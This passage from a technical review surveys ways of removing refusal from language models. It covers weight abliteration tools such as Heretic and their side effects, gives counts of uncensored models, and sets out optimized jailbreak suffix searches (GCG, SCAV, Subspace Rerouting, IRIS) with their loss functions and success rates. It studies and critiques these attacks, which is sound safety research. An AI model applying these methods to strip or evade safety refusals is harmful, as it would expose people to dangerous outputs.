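The effect on the rest of the model also depends on which program removes refusal. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four open-source programs on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and ran benchmarks with three of them on three models. DECCP and ErisForge apply the edit in a single pass. Heretic searches automatically for the layers and edit strengths that leave the fewest refusals while changing harmless replies as little as possible. GSM8K scores fell by an average of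 0.1 points with DECCP, 0.3 with ErisForge and 7.8 with Heretic.

Most of Heretic's average drop comes from one model, Yi-1.5-9B, whose score fell from 70.9% to 52.1%, far outside the margin of error. DECCP left the same model at 72.4%, slightly above where it started. Young suggests that the circuits for math and refusal may overlap. If they do, DECCP should have lowered the score too, unless it removed less refusal. The comparison cannot settle whether they overlap, because Young did not match the programs on how much refusal they removed, and DECCP may have preserved the model's math ability only by changing the model less.

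Harder questions can reveal losses that don't show up on MMLU. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), Heretic brought a model down to 7 refusals on 100 prompts. The model's scores on general tests fell by an average of 12.3% relative to the original, and by 27.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Stronger edits lowered TruthfulQA scores by up to 21.8%, while GSM8K scores showed no significant loss at any strength. GSM8K was the most fragile test in Young's comparison, so the damage varies with the model and the edit, and refusal does not seem to be tied to one particular ability.

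Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, also tend to lose ability when refusal is removed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four of them on competition math, GPQA Diamond and a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, and the edited versions generally did worse.

The usual safeguard would not have caught the military model's losses. Both Heretic and the selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues limit the KL divergence between the original and edited models, but they compute it only for the first word of the reply. The military model's divergence was just 0.10. A later study, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), measured 42 edited models on five benchmarks and found average changes between −4.2 and +0.9 points. First-word divergence had essentially no correlation with the loss of ability (−0.03). Divergence over whole replies had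 a stronger correlation (−0.48), which makes sense because an edited model can begin an answer normally and go wrong later.

### Changes in disposition

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested models' inclinations rather than the abilities that benchmarks measure. Each model played the research director of a fund and bet on whether a stock would rise or fall over the following week. The original and edited versions of two models (Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B) each made five bets per stock per week on 60 Warsaw stocks over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions. Both versions of a model read identical briefings, and weekly price movements are close to a coin flip, so a steady difference between the versions reflects inclination, not skill.

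The edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so good news alone does not explain it. Neither model became better at picking stocks. When asked to criticize their own decisions, both edited models used fewer words of doubt. The rate fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma but rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

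Fafuła preregistered the prediction about optimism, but the finding about doubt is exploratory. Another preregistered prediction, that edited models would report very low confidence less often, failed because hardly any model ever reported such low confidence.

Fafuła argues that the edited models aren't just speaking more freely, because the original models never refused this task and greater freedom should have moved confidence the same way in both models. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that removing the refusal direction in particular caused the changes. Both edited models came from a single publisher whose exact procedure is not public, and Fafuła did not compare them with models that had a random direction removed. The way a model is packaged can also produce false effects. Fafuła discarded a full run of the edited Gemma because it came with an outdated chat template that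 garbled the system prompt.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes the missing control, ablating a random direction, on a different task. The experiments insert a vector for a concept into a model's activations and test whether the model detects it. Partly ablating the refusal direction improved detection, measured as hits minus false alarms, in all five models tested. The largest gains ranged from 14.6 points on OLMo-3.1-32B to 58.2 on Gemma3-27B. Ablating a random direction of matched size mostly gave no improvement. So at least some side effects are specific to the refusal direction, and this one would count as an improvement.

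### Where the side effects come from

Because the refusal vector is a difference in means, it picks up every consistent difference between harmful prompts and everyday instructions, including topic and tone. It is roughly a sum:

$$r \approx r_{\text{refusal}} + r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{topic}} + r_{\text{tone}}.$$

Directional ablation cannot tell these parts apart. Take a space with two dimensions, where the first coordinate measures refusal and the second measures formal tone, and suppose the extracted direction is $\hat{r} = (0.8, 0.6)$. A harmless but formal prompt has the activation $x = (0, 10)$. Its dot product with $\hat{r}$ is 6, so ablation gives

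$$x' = (0, 10) - 6 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (-4.8, 6.4).$$

The prompt has lost 36% of its formal tone, and its amount of refusal has dropped from zero to a negative value.

Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tried to cancel out the topic by using harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones. Requests about hacking, for example, were paired with questions about defensive security. The resulting directions hardly worked on Qwen 3.5 2B, which still refused at least 9 of 10 test prompts at every strength. With unmatched harmless prompts, editing any one of six layers stopped all ten refusals.

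Petrov argues that the matched difference is about ten times shorter, and therefore too weak to affect the model. This can't be right for standard ablation, because the formula uses a vector of length one, so the original length drops out. It could apply to Petrov's own program if that does not rescale the vectors. A likelier general reason is that a short difference is harder to estimate, since random variation between prompts makes up more of it. Petrov's test also covers only one small model and ten prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, which took both groups of prompts from a single dataset, did get a working direction from larger models. Matching may therefore be harder to do well than it looks, but not impossible.

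Refined versions of the edit keep the ordinary prompts and clean the vector afterwards. Projected ablation removes the part of $r$ that lies along the average harmless activation. If $\hat{\nu}$ is that average scaled to length one, then

$$r' = r - (r \cdot \hat{\nu})\,\hat{\nu}.$$

The new vector is at right angles to the average harmless activation, so ablating it leaves that average unchanged. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) extends the idea to coding, logic, math and style. It finds that the standard vector overlaps with directions for these abilities, and subtracts the overlap before making the edit. Other refinements apply the edit at partial strength, or restore each row of the weight matrix to its original length so that the overall scale of the outputs stays the same.

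In the example above, removing the tone component from $\hat{r}$ leaves the direction $(1, 0)$, and ablating that direction doesn't change the formal prompt $(0, 10)$. But this works only if tone plays no part in how the model refuses. Suppose the model's real refusal signal lies along $(0.8, 0.6)$, so that a harmful prompt with 10 units of it has the activation $(8, 6)$. Ablating $(1, 0)$ turns this into $(0, 6)$, which still contains 3.6 units of the signal. When refusal overlaps with something useful, the attacker has to either leave some of the refusal signal in place or remove some of what is useful.

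### Results on recent models

Heretic's developer has reported that directional ablation works easily on older models but often fails on the latest ones. To test this, Young edited an older and a newer model from each of several families, with the same search budget and limit on first-word divergence. The WildGuard classifier then classified the edited models' replies to 972 harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model still refused, for the four pairs of larger models. The last column is for arbitrary-rank ablation, which adjusts each matrix until its outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones, without using a refusal direction.

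| Model | Unedited | Plain difference in means | Projected, row lengths restored | Arbitrary-rank ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
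| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The refined edit beats the plain one on every model, often by a wide margin. This is probably because a cleaner vector disturbs harmless replies less, which lets the search remove more refusal before it reaches the limit.

Newer models are not consistently harder to edit along a direction. Olmo-3.1 is much harder to edit this way than its predecessor, but the newer Mistral is no harder than the older one. Small differences in the table mean little, because repeating the search on two smaller models with a different random seed changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and once by 25.

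These figures also understate what attackers can achieve. A publicly shared edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4% of the same prompts and one of Olmo-3.1-32B only 0.7%, with average benchmark scores within a point of the originals. However, the HarmBench classifier labeled only about three quarters of the non-refusals from Young's edited models as harmful.

Part of the resistance comes from architecture. The proof that orthogonalization equals ablation assumes that each matrix writes straight to the residual stream. The Gemma and OLMo models in the table first rescale each coordinate of the matrix's output, which can reintroduce the direction that the edit removed. For example, the vector $(-1.6, 1.2)$ has no component along $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, but doubling its second coordinate gives $(-1.6, 2.4)$, whose dot product with $\hat{r}$ is 0.96. Correcting the projected edit for this rescaling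 lowered refusals on all four models, by 19.9 points on Gemma-4-31B. But that model's average benchmark score then dropped by 21.4 points, and its score on one coding test dropped by 53. Developers can also train models to resist the edit, though Young did not examine whether any of these models had such training.

There is less evidence on mixture-of-experts models. These models replace the single MLP in each layer with many, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them, so the edit has to cover every expert's output matrix. Both of Fafuła's models are of this kind, and the edited versions refused 0 to 17% of the time on six sensitive prompts, while the originals refused nearly always. The edit can therefore work on such models, but six prompts are too few to tell how reliably.

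*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* finds that, in reasoning models, the refusal direction at the end of the prompt has little similarity to the one in the chain of thought. An edit based on the prompt may therefore leave in place a signal that makes the model refuse while it is reasoning. Young switched reasoning off, so the results above don't cover this case.

### Use in practice

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) provides the best count of modified models, covering Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, and 8,164 compressed copies that people can run on ordinary computers. Producers released about 89 originals a month before Heretic appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Heretic accounted for over half of new originals in early 2026.

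These totals include models altered by fine-tuning, and 10a Labs could not identify the method for about a fifth of the originals. 10a Labs also used a language model to classify them and did not check the results by hand.

Downloads are a rougher measure of use, because people may download a model and never run it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models of all kinds, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few very popular models raise that average; even the tenth most downloaded had 2.6 million.

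10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them. The classifier labeled a quarter of the applications explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The number of applications began growing in mid-2025, months before Heretic was released, as the compressed copies became easier to install. Deleting an original from Hugging Face has a limited effect because other accounts and sites still offer copies of the same model.

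## Prompts optimized to suppress the refusal direction

An attacker can search for a prompt whose activations contain little of the refusal direction, instead of changing the model to remove that direction. Like GCG, the search requires a copy of the weights, but it produces text.

### How ordinary suffixes affect the refusal signal

GCG suffixes already suppress the refusal direction, although GCG's loss depends only on the output. Arditi and colleagues tested one suffix that works on Qwen 1.8B Chat, using 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses. They ran each instruction alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, and measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token of the prompt. The similarity was high for the instructions alone and with a random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to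 about the level of harmless instructions.

Changes in attention explain much of the drop. Each layer's attention step has several heads that work in parallel, and each head weights earlier tokens differently. Arditi and colleagues picked out the eight heads whose outputs add most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction, but when the adversarial suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead and added much less to the refusal direction.

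That analysis covers one suffix on one small model, as Arditi and colleagues point out. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) likewise finds that jailbreak prompts lower the similarity to the refusal direction, and *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention to the harmful request falls sharply during GCG searches on four models. By contrast, the work that introduced representation engineering found that adversarial suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can hold if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. *From Stories to Features* (2026) also suggests that a successful suffix does more than make a request look harmless. Across several models, GCG suffixes moved activations toward concepts such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure before the model generated any text.

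*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) is the largest study of the mechanism. The researchers made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. A suffix can influence the reply directly, when the reply's tokens attend to it, or indirectly, through the template tokens between the user's request and the reply. Nearly every jailbreak failed when the researchers stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix, while blocking the direct route had much less effect. With the template route blocked, most jailbreaks failed even when the researchers began the reply with an agreeing opening, so the suffix does more than obtain an agreeing first word.

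They also tried the reverse. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same instruction and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This made the failed attack work in most cases.

To measure how far a suffix takes over these tokens, let $Y$ be the total output of the attention step at the last template token, and $Y_T$ the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$. The dominance of $T$ is

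$$D_T = \frac{Y_T \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

The parts add up to $Y$, so the dominance scores of all groups add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreak instructions, while the harmful request's share shrank. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest.

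A correlation of that size could have other causes, but two interventions support a causal link. Adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention to the suffix raised the average suffix's success rate across requests from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, where plain GCG already reached 35%, the gain was only 3.5 points. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens cut the success rate of a set of GCG prompts from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model.

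### From a target reply to a boundary

If successful suffixes suppress the refusal signal, a search could optimize for that suppression directly. GCG does so only indirectly, by maximizing the probability of an agreeing opening that the attacker writes in advance. *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the model often wouldn't begin a compliant answer with this opening, so its probability is a poor guide to whether the attack works.

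The alternative is to draw a boundary in activation space between prompts the model refuses and prompts it accepts, then search for text that moves a harmful prompt to the accepted side. This needs no target reply, and the same boundary works for every request. The program can also stop each run at the layer where the boundary lies, without computing the later layers.

Xu and colleagues draw the boundary with a linear classifier. For an activation $x$, the classifier estimates the probability that the model regards the prompt as malicious:

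$$P_m(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^{\top}x + b),$$

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The vector $w$, called the safety concept activation vector (SCAV), plays the role of the refusal direction. Xu and colleagues fit $w$ and $b$ to 140 malicious and 140 safe instructions. From layer 10 or 11 onward, the classifier is right on more than 95% of new instructions for Llama 2 and Vicuna. It does much worse on Alpaca, a model without safety training.

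Someone who can change activations directly can compute the smallest change that crosses the boundary. The quickest way to lower $w^{\top}x + b$ is to move against $w$, and the distance needed to bring the probability down to a threshold $P_0$ is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - b - w^{\top}x}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where a negative value means moving against $w$. Suppose $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -1$ and $x = (1, 1)$. Then $w^{\top}x + b = 6$, which corresponds to a probability of 99.8%. To reach 1%, this sum has to fall to −4.6. Since $w$ has length 5, the activation must move $10.6 / 5$, or about 2.1 units. A prompt that is already below the threshold stays where it is, so the method avoids the fixed dose that makes plain subtraction clumsy. Applied across several layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, it obtained answers that GPT-4 rated useful for 92% of 50 AdvBench instructions.

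An attacker who can only supply text has no such formula and must search. If $x_S$ is the last-layer activation with the attack prompt $S$ added and $x$ the activation without it, Xu and colleagues minimize

$$P_m(x_S)\,\lVert x_S - x \rVert.$$

The first factor rewards prompts that the classifier rates as safe. The second rewards staying close to the original request, which should keep the reply coherent. Taken literally, the product is also zero for a prompt that changes nothing, but the search probably avoids this because it starts from handwritten jailbreaks, which change a lot. The search uses the genetic algorithm from AutoDAN, an older attack, which varies and recombines jailbreak prompts and keeps the best.

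Optimizing prompts to suppress the refusal direction produced useful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 44% of the same 50 instructions, compared with 14% for AutoDAN with its usual objective and 10% for GCG. AutoDAN is the better comparison because only the objective differs. The optimized prompts were less than half as effective as changing the activations directly, and about half of the replies contained flaws such as repetition.

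### Moving along the acceptance direction

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, tested a similar objective with GCG's search. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts that resemble each other in format and length, and reduced the activations to their first two principal components. The acceptance direction, $e_a$, points from the center of the harmful group to the center of the harmless one. If $g(h(x))$ is the position of prompt $x$ in this plane and $x_0$ is the starting prompt, the search maximizes

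$$\left[g(h(x)) - g(h(x_0))\right]^{\top} e_a.$$

This objective replaces GCG's target opening. However, a suffix can move far along the direction by changing the subject. In one illustration from Lin and colleagues, the model follows a suffix's instruction to forget the request and tell a joke. They therefore check candidates during the search, first by phrase matching and then with the HarmBench classifier, and stop at the first success. They apply the same stopping rule to the ordinary attacks. The table gives success rates in percent on the 520 AdvBench prompts.

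| Model | GCG | GCG search, acceptance objective | AutoDAN | AutoDAN search, acceptance objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 41.0 | 69.4 | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26.2 | 62.3 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 57.1 | 73.9 | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.6 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 62.3 | 80.8 | 59.8 | 46.2 |

This is the clearest evidence that changing the objective helps, because the search method, stopping rule and judge are the same in each pair of columns. The absolute rates are probably somewhat too high, because the classifier that scores the attack also determines when the search stops, so the search sometimes ends on a response the classifier has wrongly counted as a success. The gain nearly disappears with AutoDAN. Lin and colleagues attribute this to AutoDAN's reliance on random variation, which makes it less sensitive to the objective. That can't fully explain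 the result, because Xu and colleagues got a large improvement with the same genetic algorithm.

Lin and colleagues argue that the further a jailbreak moves a prompt toward the harmless group, the more likely it is to succeed. Their measurements only partly support this. On Llama-2 7B, unmodified requests lay on average 85 units from the harmless center, failed GCG attacks 73, and successful ones 46. With the new objective, even failed attacks lay only 33 units away, closer than GCG's successes. A prompt can evidently move close to the harmless group and still not get the answer the attacker wants. The gain on Gemma 7B is also odd, because that model barely separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the acceptance direction should mean little there.

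These suffixes are as unreadable as GCG's, and a filter that rejects improbable text cut the attack's success rate on 100 requests from 75% to 2%. Later attacks add a refusal-direction term to searches for suffixes that also transfer to other models (IRIS) or read as fluent text (*RAID*, 2025).

### Subspace Rerouting

The fullest version of the idea is Subspace Rerouting (SSR), which Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, tested on four chat models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It can aim at several layers at once. For each targeted layer $k$, let $x_k$ be the activation at the last token and $E_k$ the region of activation space in which the model does not refuse. The loss is

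$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, d_k(x_k, E_k),$$

where $d_k$ measures how far the activation is from the region and $\alpha_k$ sets the weight of each layer. The search swaps tokens much as GCG does. Winninger and colleagues tried three ways of defining the region.

Probe-SSR trains a linear classifier, or probe, at each targeted layer. If $p_k$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful, the loss is

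$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \alpha_k \log\left(1 - p_k(x_k)\right),$$

which falls as every probe becomes convinced that the prompt is harmless. To train the probes, Winninger and colleagues rewrote 60 harmful instructions with as few changes as possible, for instance turning a plan to hack a government database into a plan to secure it. This keeps most of the topic and wording out of the comparison. The probes were more than 95% accurate from the third layer of Llama 3.2 1B onward.

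Steering-SSR uses the refusal direction itself. It sets a target for the dot product and penalizes the squared distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \alpha_k \left((1 + a_k)\,\hat{r}_k \cdot x^{*}_k - \hat{r}_k \cdot x_k\right)^2,$$

where $x^{*}_k$ is the activation before the search began. With $a_k = -1$ the target is zero, as in directional ablation. With $a_k = -2$ it is the original amount with the sign reversed. A second term in the loss penalizes changes to the rest of the activation, but it made little difference.

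Attention-SSR targets the heads that contribute most to refusal. One version increases these heads' attention to the suffix, as GCG suffixes do. The other minimizes the heads' total output and gave slightly better results.

Winninger and colleagues filtered out open refusals by phrase matching, had a language model judge the rest, and checked unclear cases by hand. The table shows success rates in percent and times in minutes.

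| Model | Probe | Steering | Attention | GCG | No attack | Time, probe | Time per GCG attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91 | 95 | 94 | 85 | 12 | 0.1 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88 | 53 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0.3 | 94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80 | 40 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 117 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84 | 54 | 34 | 53 | 0 | 4 | 54 |

The attention results are weaker than they look. The figures for the Llama and Gemma models are based on several attempts per request, and on Qwen, targeting randomly chosen heads worked just as well. This fits Arditi's earlier finding that disabling the heads that could trigger refusal did not stop it.

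The gap between probes and steering is harder to explain, because the two define almost the same boundary. The probes' weight vectors point roughly along the refusal direction, and their offsets are near zero. Winninger and colleagues suspect a badly chosen loss. One possible fault is that the steering loss targets a particular value, so it penalizes a suffix for overshooting that value as well as for falling short. The probe loss is low for anything well past the boundary.

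As with GCG, the suffix with the lowest loss is not necessarily the best. One 16-second run on Llama 3.2 1B produced 160 candidates, 92 of which worked, but the candidate with the lowest loss got the worst score from the judge.

Many suffixes also changed the question. Llama answered nearly all requests about bombs with cake recipes that promised an "explosion" of flavor, and some suffixes led models to write Python classes named "Bomb". Winninger and colleagues trace the Python classes to their training data, since almost half of AdvBench concerns computer security. About 30% of short suffixes on Llama 3.2 1B were partly readable. Some placed the request in a simulation or gave it to a fictional character, while others added a word such as "responsibly", which made the request itself more innocent. A search that rewards harmless-looking activations will find such rewordings, so a judge has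 to decide whether the answer is still what the attacker asked for.

### Why one layer is not enough

Winninger and colleagues ran Probe-SSR on Llama 3.2 1B with three-token suffixes to see how many layers the attack must target. Targeting a single layer, about a third of the way through the model, never worked. The suffix moved the activation across the boundary at that layer, but the activation moved back within a few layers and the model refused. Adding a second target near the end raised the success rate to 54%. With a third target between the two, every attempt succeeded.

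Xu and colleagues saw the same kind of recovery when they changed activations directly. Changing the activations at one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat lowered the estimated probability of malice at that layer, but the estimate rose again in later layers. The estimate stayed low when they changed four consecutive layers.

Recovery makes sense because tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so a suffix cannot change the vectors of the harmful words before it at any layer. Later attention heads can read the harm from those vectors again and write it back to the final position. A successful suffix has to keep drawing those heads' attention away from the harmful words through the last layer. Weight orthogonalization avoids this problem because it acts on every layer.

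Winninger and colleagues also found that the refusal directions of different layers become nearly identical about two thirds of the way through all four models. They suggest that the signal has not yet settled in the early layers, so a change there doesn't last. A target in the middle would hold the activation in place until it reaches the stable part. But the test varied the number and depth of the targets together, and no run targeted the late layer alone. The test therefore shows that an early change alone is not enough, but it doesn't establish that an attack needs three targets.

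### Prompts compared with direct steering

Winninger and colleagues also compared the activations produced by suffixes with those produced by direct steering. They ran 60 harmful instructions through Llama 3.2 1B in four ways: unchanged, with random suffixes, with successful Steering-SSR suffixes, and with activations steered directly along the refusal direction at the layers the suffixes had targeted. In the deeper layers, activations from the first three conditions were close together, and the steered activations were separate from them. Measured by KL divergence, SSR suffixes disturbed the activations about as much as random suffixes did.

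The suffixes also kept the activations on the harmless side of the refusal direction throughout the model, including at layers the search had not targeted. The steered activations, by contrast, drifted back toward refusal between interventions.

Part of this result is true by construction, since a prompt can only produce activations that some text produces. The comparison also used a strong form of steering that reversed the sign of the refusal component instead of setting it to zero, and plain ablation might have kept activations closer to normal. Still, the result supports the assumption behind Panickssery's steering tests that some prompt can probably do what steering does, since a search found such prompts within minutes.

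Text cannot reach every target, though. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched for suffixes that imitate steering against refusal on four small models and judged the replies to 22 harmful prompts with the HarmBench classifier. The suffixes raised the jailbreak rate, but the effect was much weaker than when the same method steered models into writing German. Aiming for a larger change eventually made the suffixes worse, because they no longer matched the target.

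### Activation-Guided GCG

A much less favorable result comes from Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*. They searched for a single suffix to use on every request to Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had published for this model. Their broadest objective, "All", penalizes the direction at every layer and every position:

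$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{L\,|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \left(\hat{r} \cdot x_p^{(l)}\right)^2,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of token positions. "Layer" keeps only the layer the direction came from, "Token" keeps only one position, and "Single" keeps one layer at one position. "Negative" also uses one layer and position but drops the square, so the search can push the component below zero. Cakar and colleagues gave every search, including plain GCG, the same small number of steps. The table shows success rates in percent on new harmful prompts.

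| Method | Phrase matching | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Token | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer | 81 | 3 | 1 |
| Negative | 81 | 3 | 3 |
| Single | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Directional ablation | 98 | 54 | 62 |

The All objective comes close to directional ablation on phrase matching, but the HarmBench classifier found harmful answers to only 1% of prompts, against 62% for ablation. Phrase matching is unreliable here because it counts 39% of replies as successes before any attack (first row), although neither classifier found any of those replies harmful.

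Ablating the refusal direction works, so the direction itself doesn't explain why optimized suffixes can fail. Ablation removes one component of each activation and leaves the rest in place, so the model still represents what the user asked for. A suffix can reduce that component only by changing the text, which changes much else too. The loss doesn't reward answering the question, so an off-topic reply or a refusal in unusual words scores as well as a harmful answer. The joke in the study by Lin and colleagues and the cake recipes from SSR are both failures of this kind.

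Lin and colleagues reached 69% on the same model, by the same classifier, because they searched separately for each request and used the classifier to check candidates along the way, which discards suffixes that change the subject. Cakar and colleagues searched briefly for one suffix to use on every request, and chose it by its loss. Their GCG baseline also did poorly, scoring 0%, while HarmBench's own runs got 20% from a single GCG suffix on this model.

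Cakar and colleagues conclude from All's lead that refusal is spread across the whole forward pass, though they acknowledge that a broader objective might instead give the search more useful gradients. The ranking also depends on the classifier: All leads Single 9% to 6% under Llama Guard, but Single leads All 4% to 1% under the HarmBench classifier. These three-point gaps are weak evidence because each objective has only one suffix.

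The 33-fold speedup also reported in the abstract comes from a separate method, Soft-GCG. It gives each position in the suffix a blend of all possible tokens, gradually adjusts the blend using gradients, and sharpens it until one token remains, whereas GCG swaps whole tokens. Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG. But its loss is the probability of a target reply, as in GCG, and does not use the refusal direction.

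Soft-GCG's success rate on Gemma 3, measured by phrase matching, fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way, which would protect them against attacks on a single direction. But Soft-GCG never measures the refusal direction, so these results can't show that this is why the rate fell. Cakar and colleagues ran the activation-guided version only on Llama-2 7B, so its effect on larger models is unknown.

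### How much computation the internal objective saves

SSR is much faster than GCG. On Llama 3.2 1B, Probe-SSR took about 20 seconds per jailbreak, and the fastest took 14, while each GCG attempt took 94 minutes. This is partly because SSR can stop computing at the last targeted layer, which for some attacks meant running only a third of the model, and because it can work with very short suffixes. Training the probes takes about 15 minutes, but only once per model. On Gemma 2 2B the difference was smaller, with SSR taking 4 minutes and GCG 54.

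GCG's low success rates in this comparison need more caution. Only 13 of 245 GCG attempts on Llama 3.2 1B succeeded, or about 5%. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports 39.9% for GCG on the same model when judged by GPT-4o, and 68.7% when judged by phrase matching. The prompts and judges differ, but a gap that large suggests Winninger and colleagues ran a weak version of GCG. Their 0% on Llama 3.2 3B comes from only 24 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%. The 53% on Gemma favors GCG because it counts a request as broken if any of ten attempts worked, while a single attempt succeeded 20% of the time.

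Even on AdvBench alone, *Sockpuppetting* (2026) finds that published GCG attack success rates for Llama-2 7B range from 23.7% to 88%, so a new method's margin over GCG depends on which published result is used as the baseline.

The time saving on Llama 3.2 1B would remain even with a better baseline. If GCG succeeded on 40% of its 94-minute attempts, it would still need about four hours per success. But Soft-GCG's speedup suggests that some of that saving might be possible without looking inside the model. Lin and colleagues changed only the objective and found a gain of 17 to 36 points on the three Llama models. That gain is substantial but much smaller than the gap between 88% and 6%, and they did not report a speedup.

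Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and SSR's evidence comes from models with at most 3 billion. Anyone who can run the search has the model's weights and can remove the refusal direction with little compute, which is simpler than searching for a prompt. The time saved therefore matters mainly to an attacker who needs the jailbreak as text, usually for a model whose weights they do not have.

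## Transfer to other requests and other models

An attacker without access to a model's weights has to search for a jailbreak on another model and hope that it transfers. GCG searches for a suffix that makes one model more likely to open its reply with particular words, but another model may tend to open with different ones. If many chat models produce refusals in a similar way, a suffix that suppresses the refusal direction should transfer better. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in an attack called IRIS, which transfers well to several closed models, though the refusal direction is only one of the reasons.

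### Picking the best of 50 suffixes

Before changing GCG's objective, Huang and colleagues measured how far ordinary GCG suffixes already carry over. They made one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests and tried every suffix on every request. Let $J(q_i, x_j)$ be 1 if Llama Guard 2 labels the reply to request $q_i$ with suffix $x_j$ harmful, and 0 otherwise. The usual success rate tries each suffix only on its own request, while the best-suffix rate uses the one that works on the most requests:

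$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{own}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(q_i, x_i), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(q_i, x_j).$$

On Llama-2, suffixes worked on the requests they were made for 34% of the time, and the best single suffix reached 88%. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. When suffixes made on Llama-3 were tried on Vicuna, the rate went from 44% to 94%. Sometimes the best suffix failed on the request it was made for.

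None of this could happen on the source model if GCG found the best possible suffix for each request. The searches evidently stop far short of that, and a few runs do better by chance. Chance explains only part of the difference, because some requests kept producing better suffixes than others when Huang and colleagues repeated the search with ten random seeds. Choosing the best suffix and testing it on the same 50 requests inflates its success rate a little, but Llama-2's best suffix still worked on 80% of a separate set of 50.

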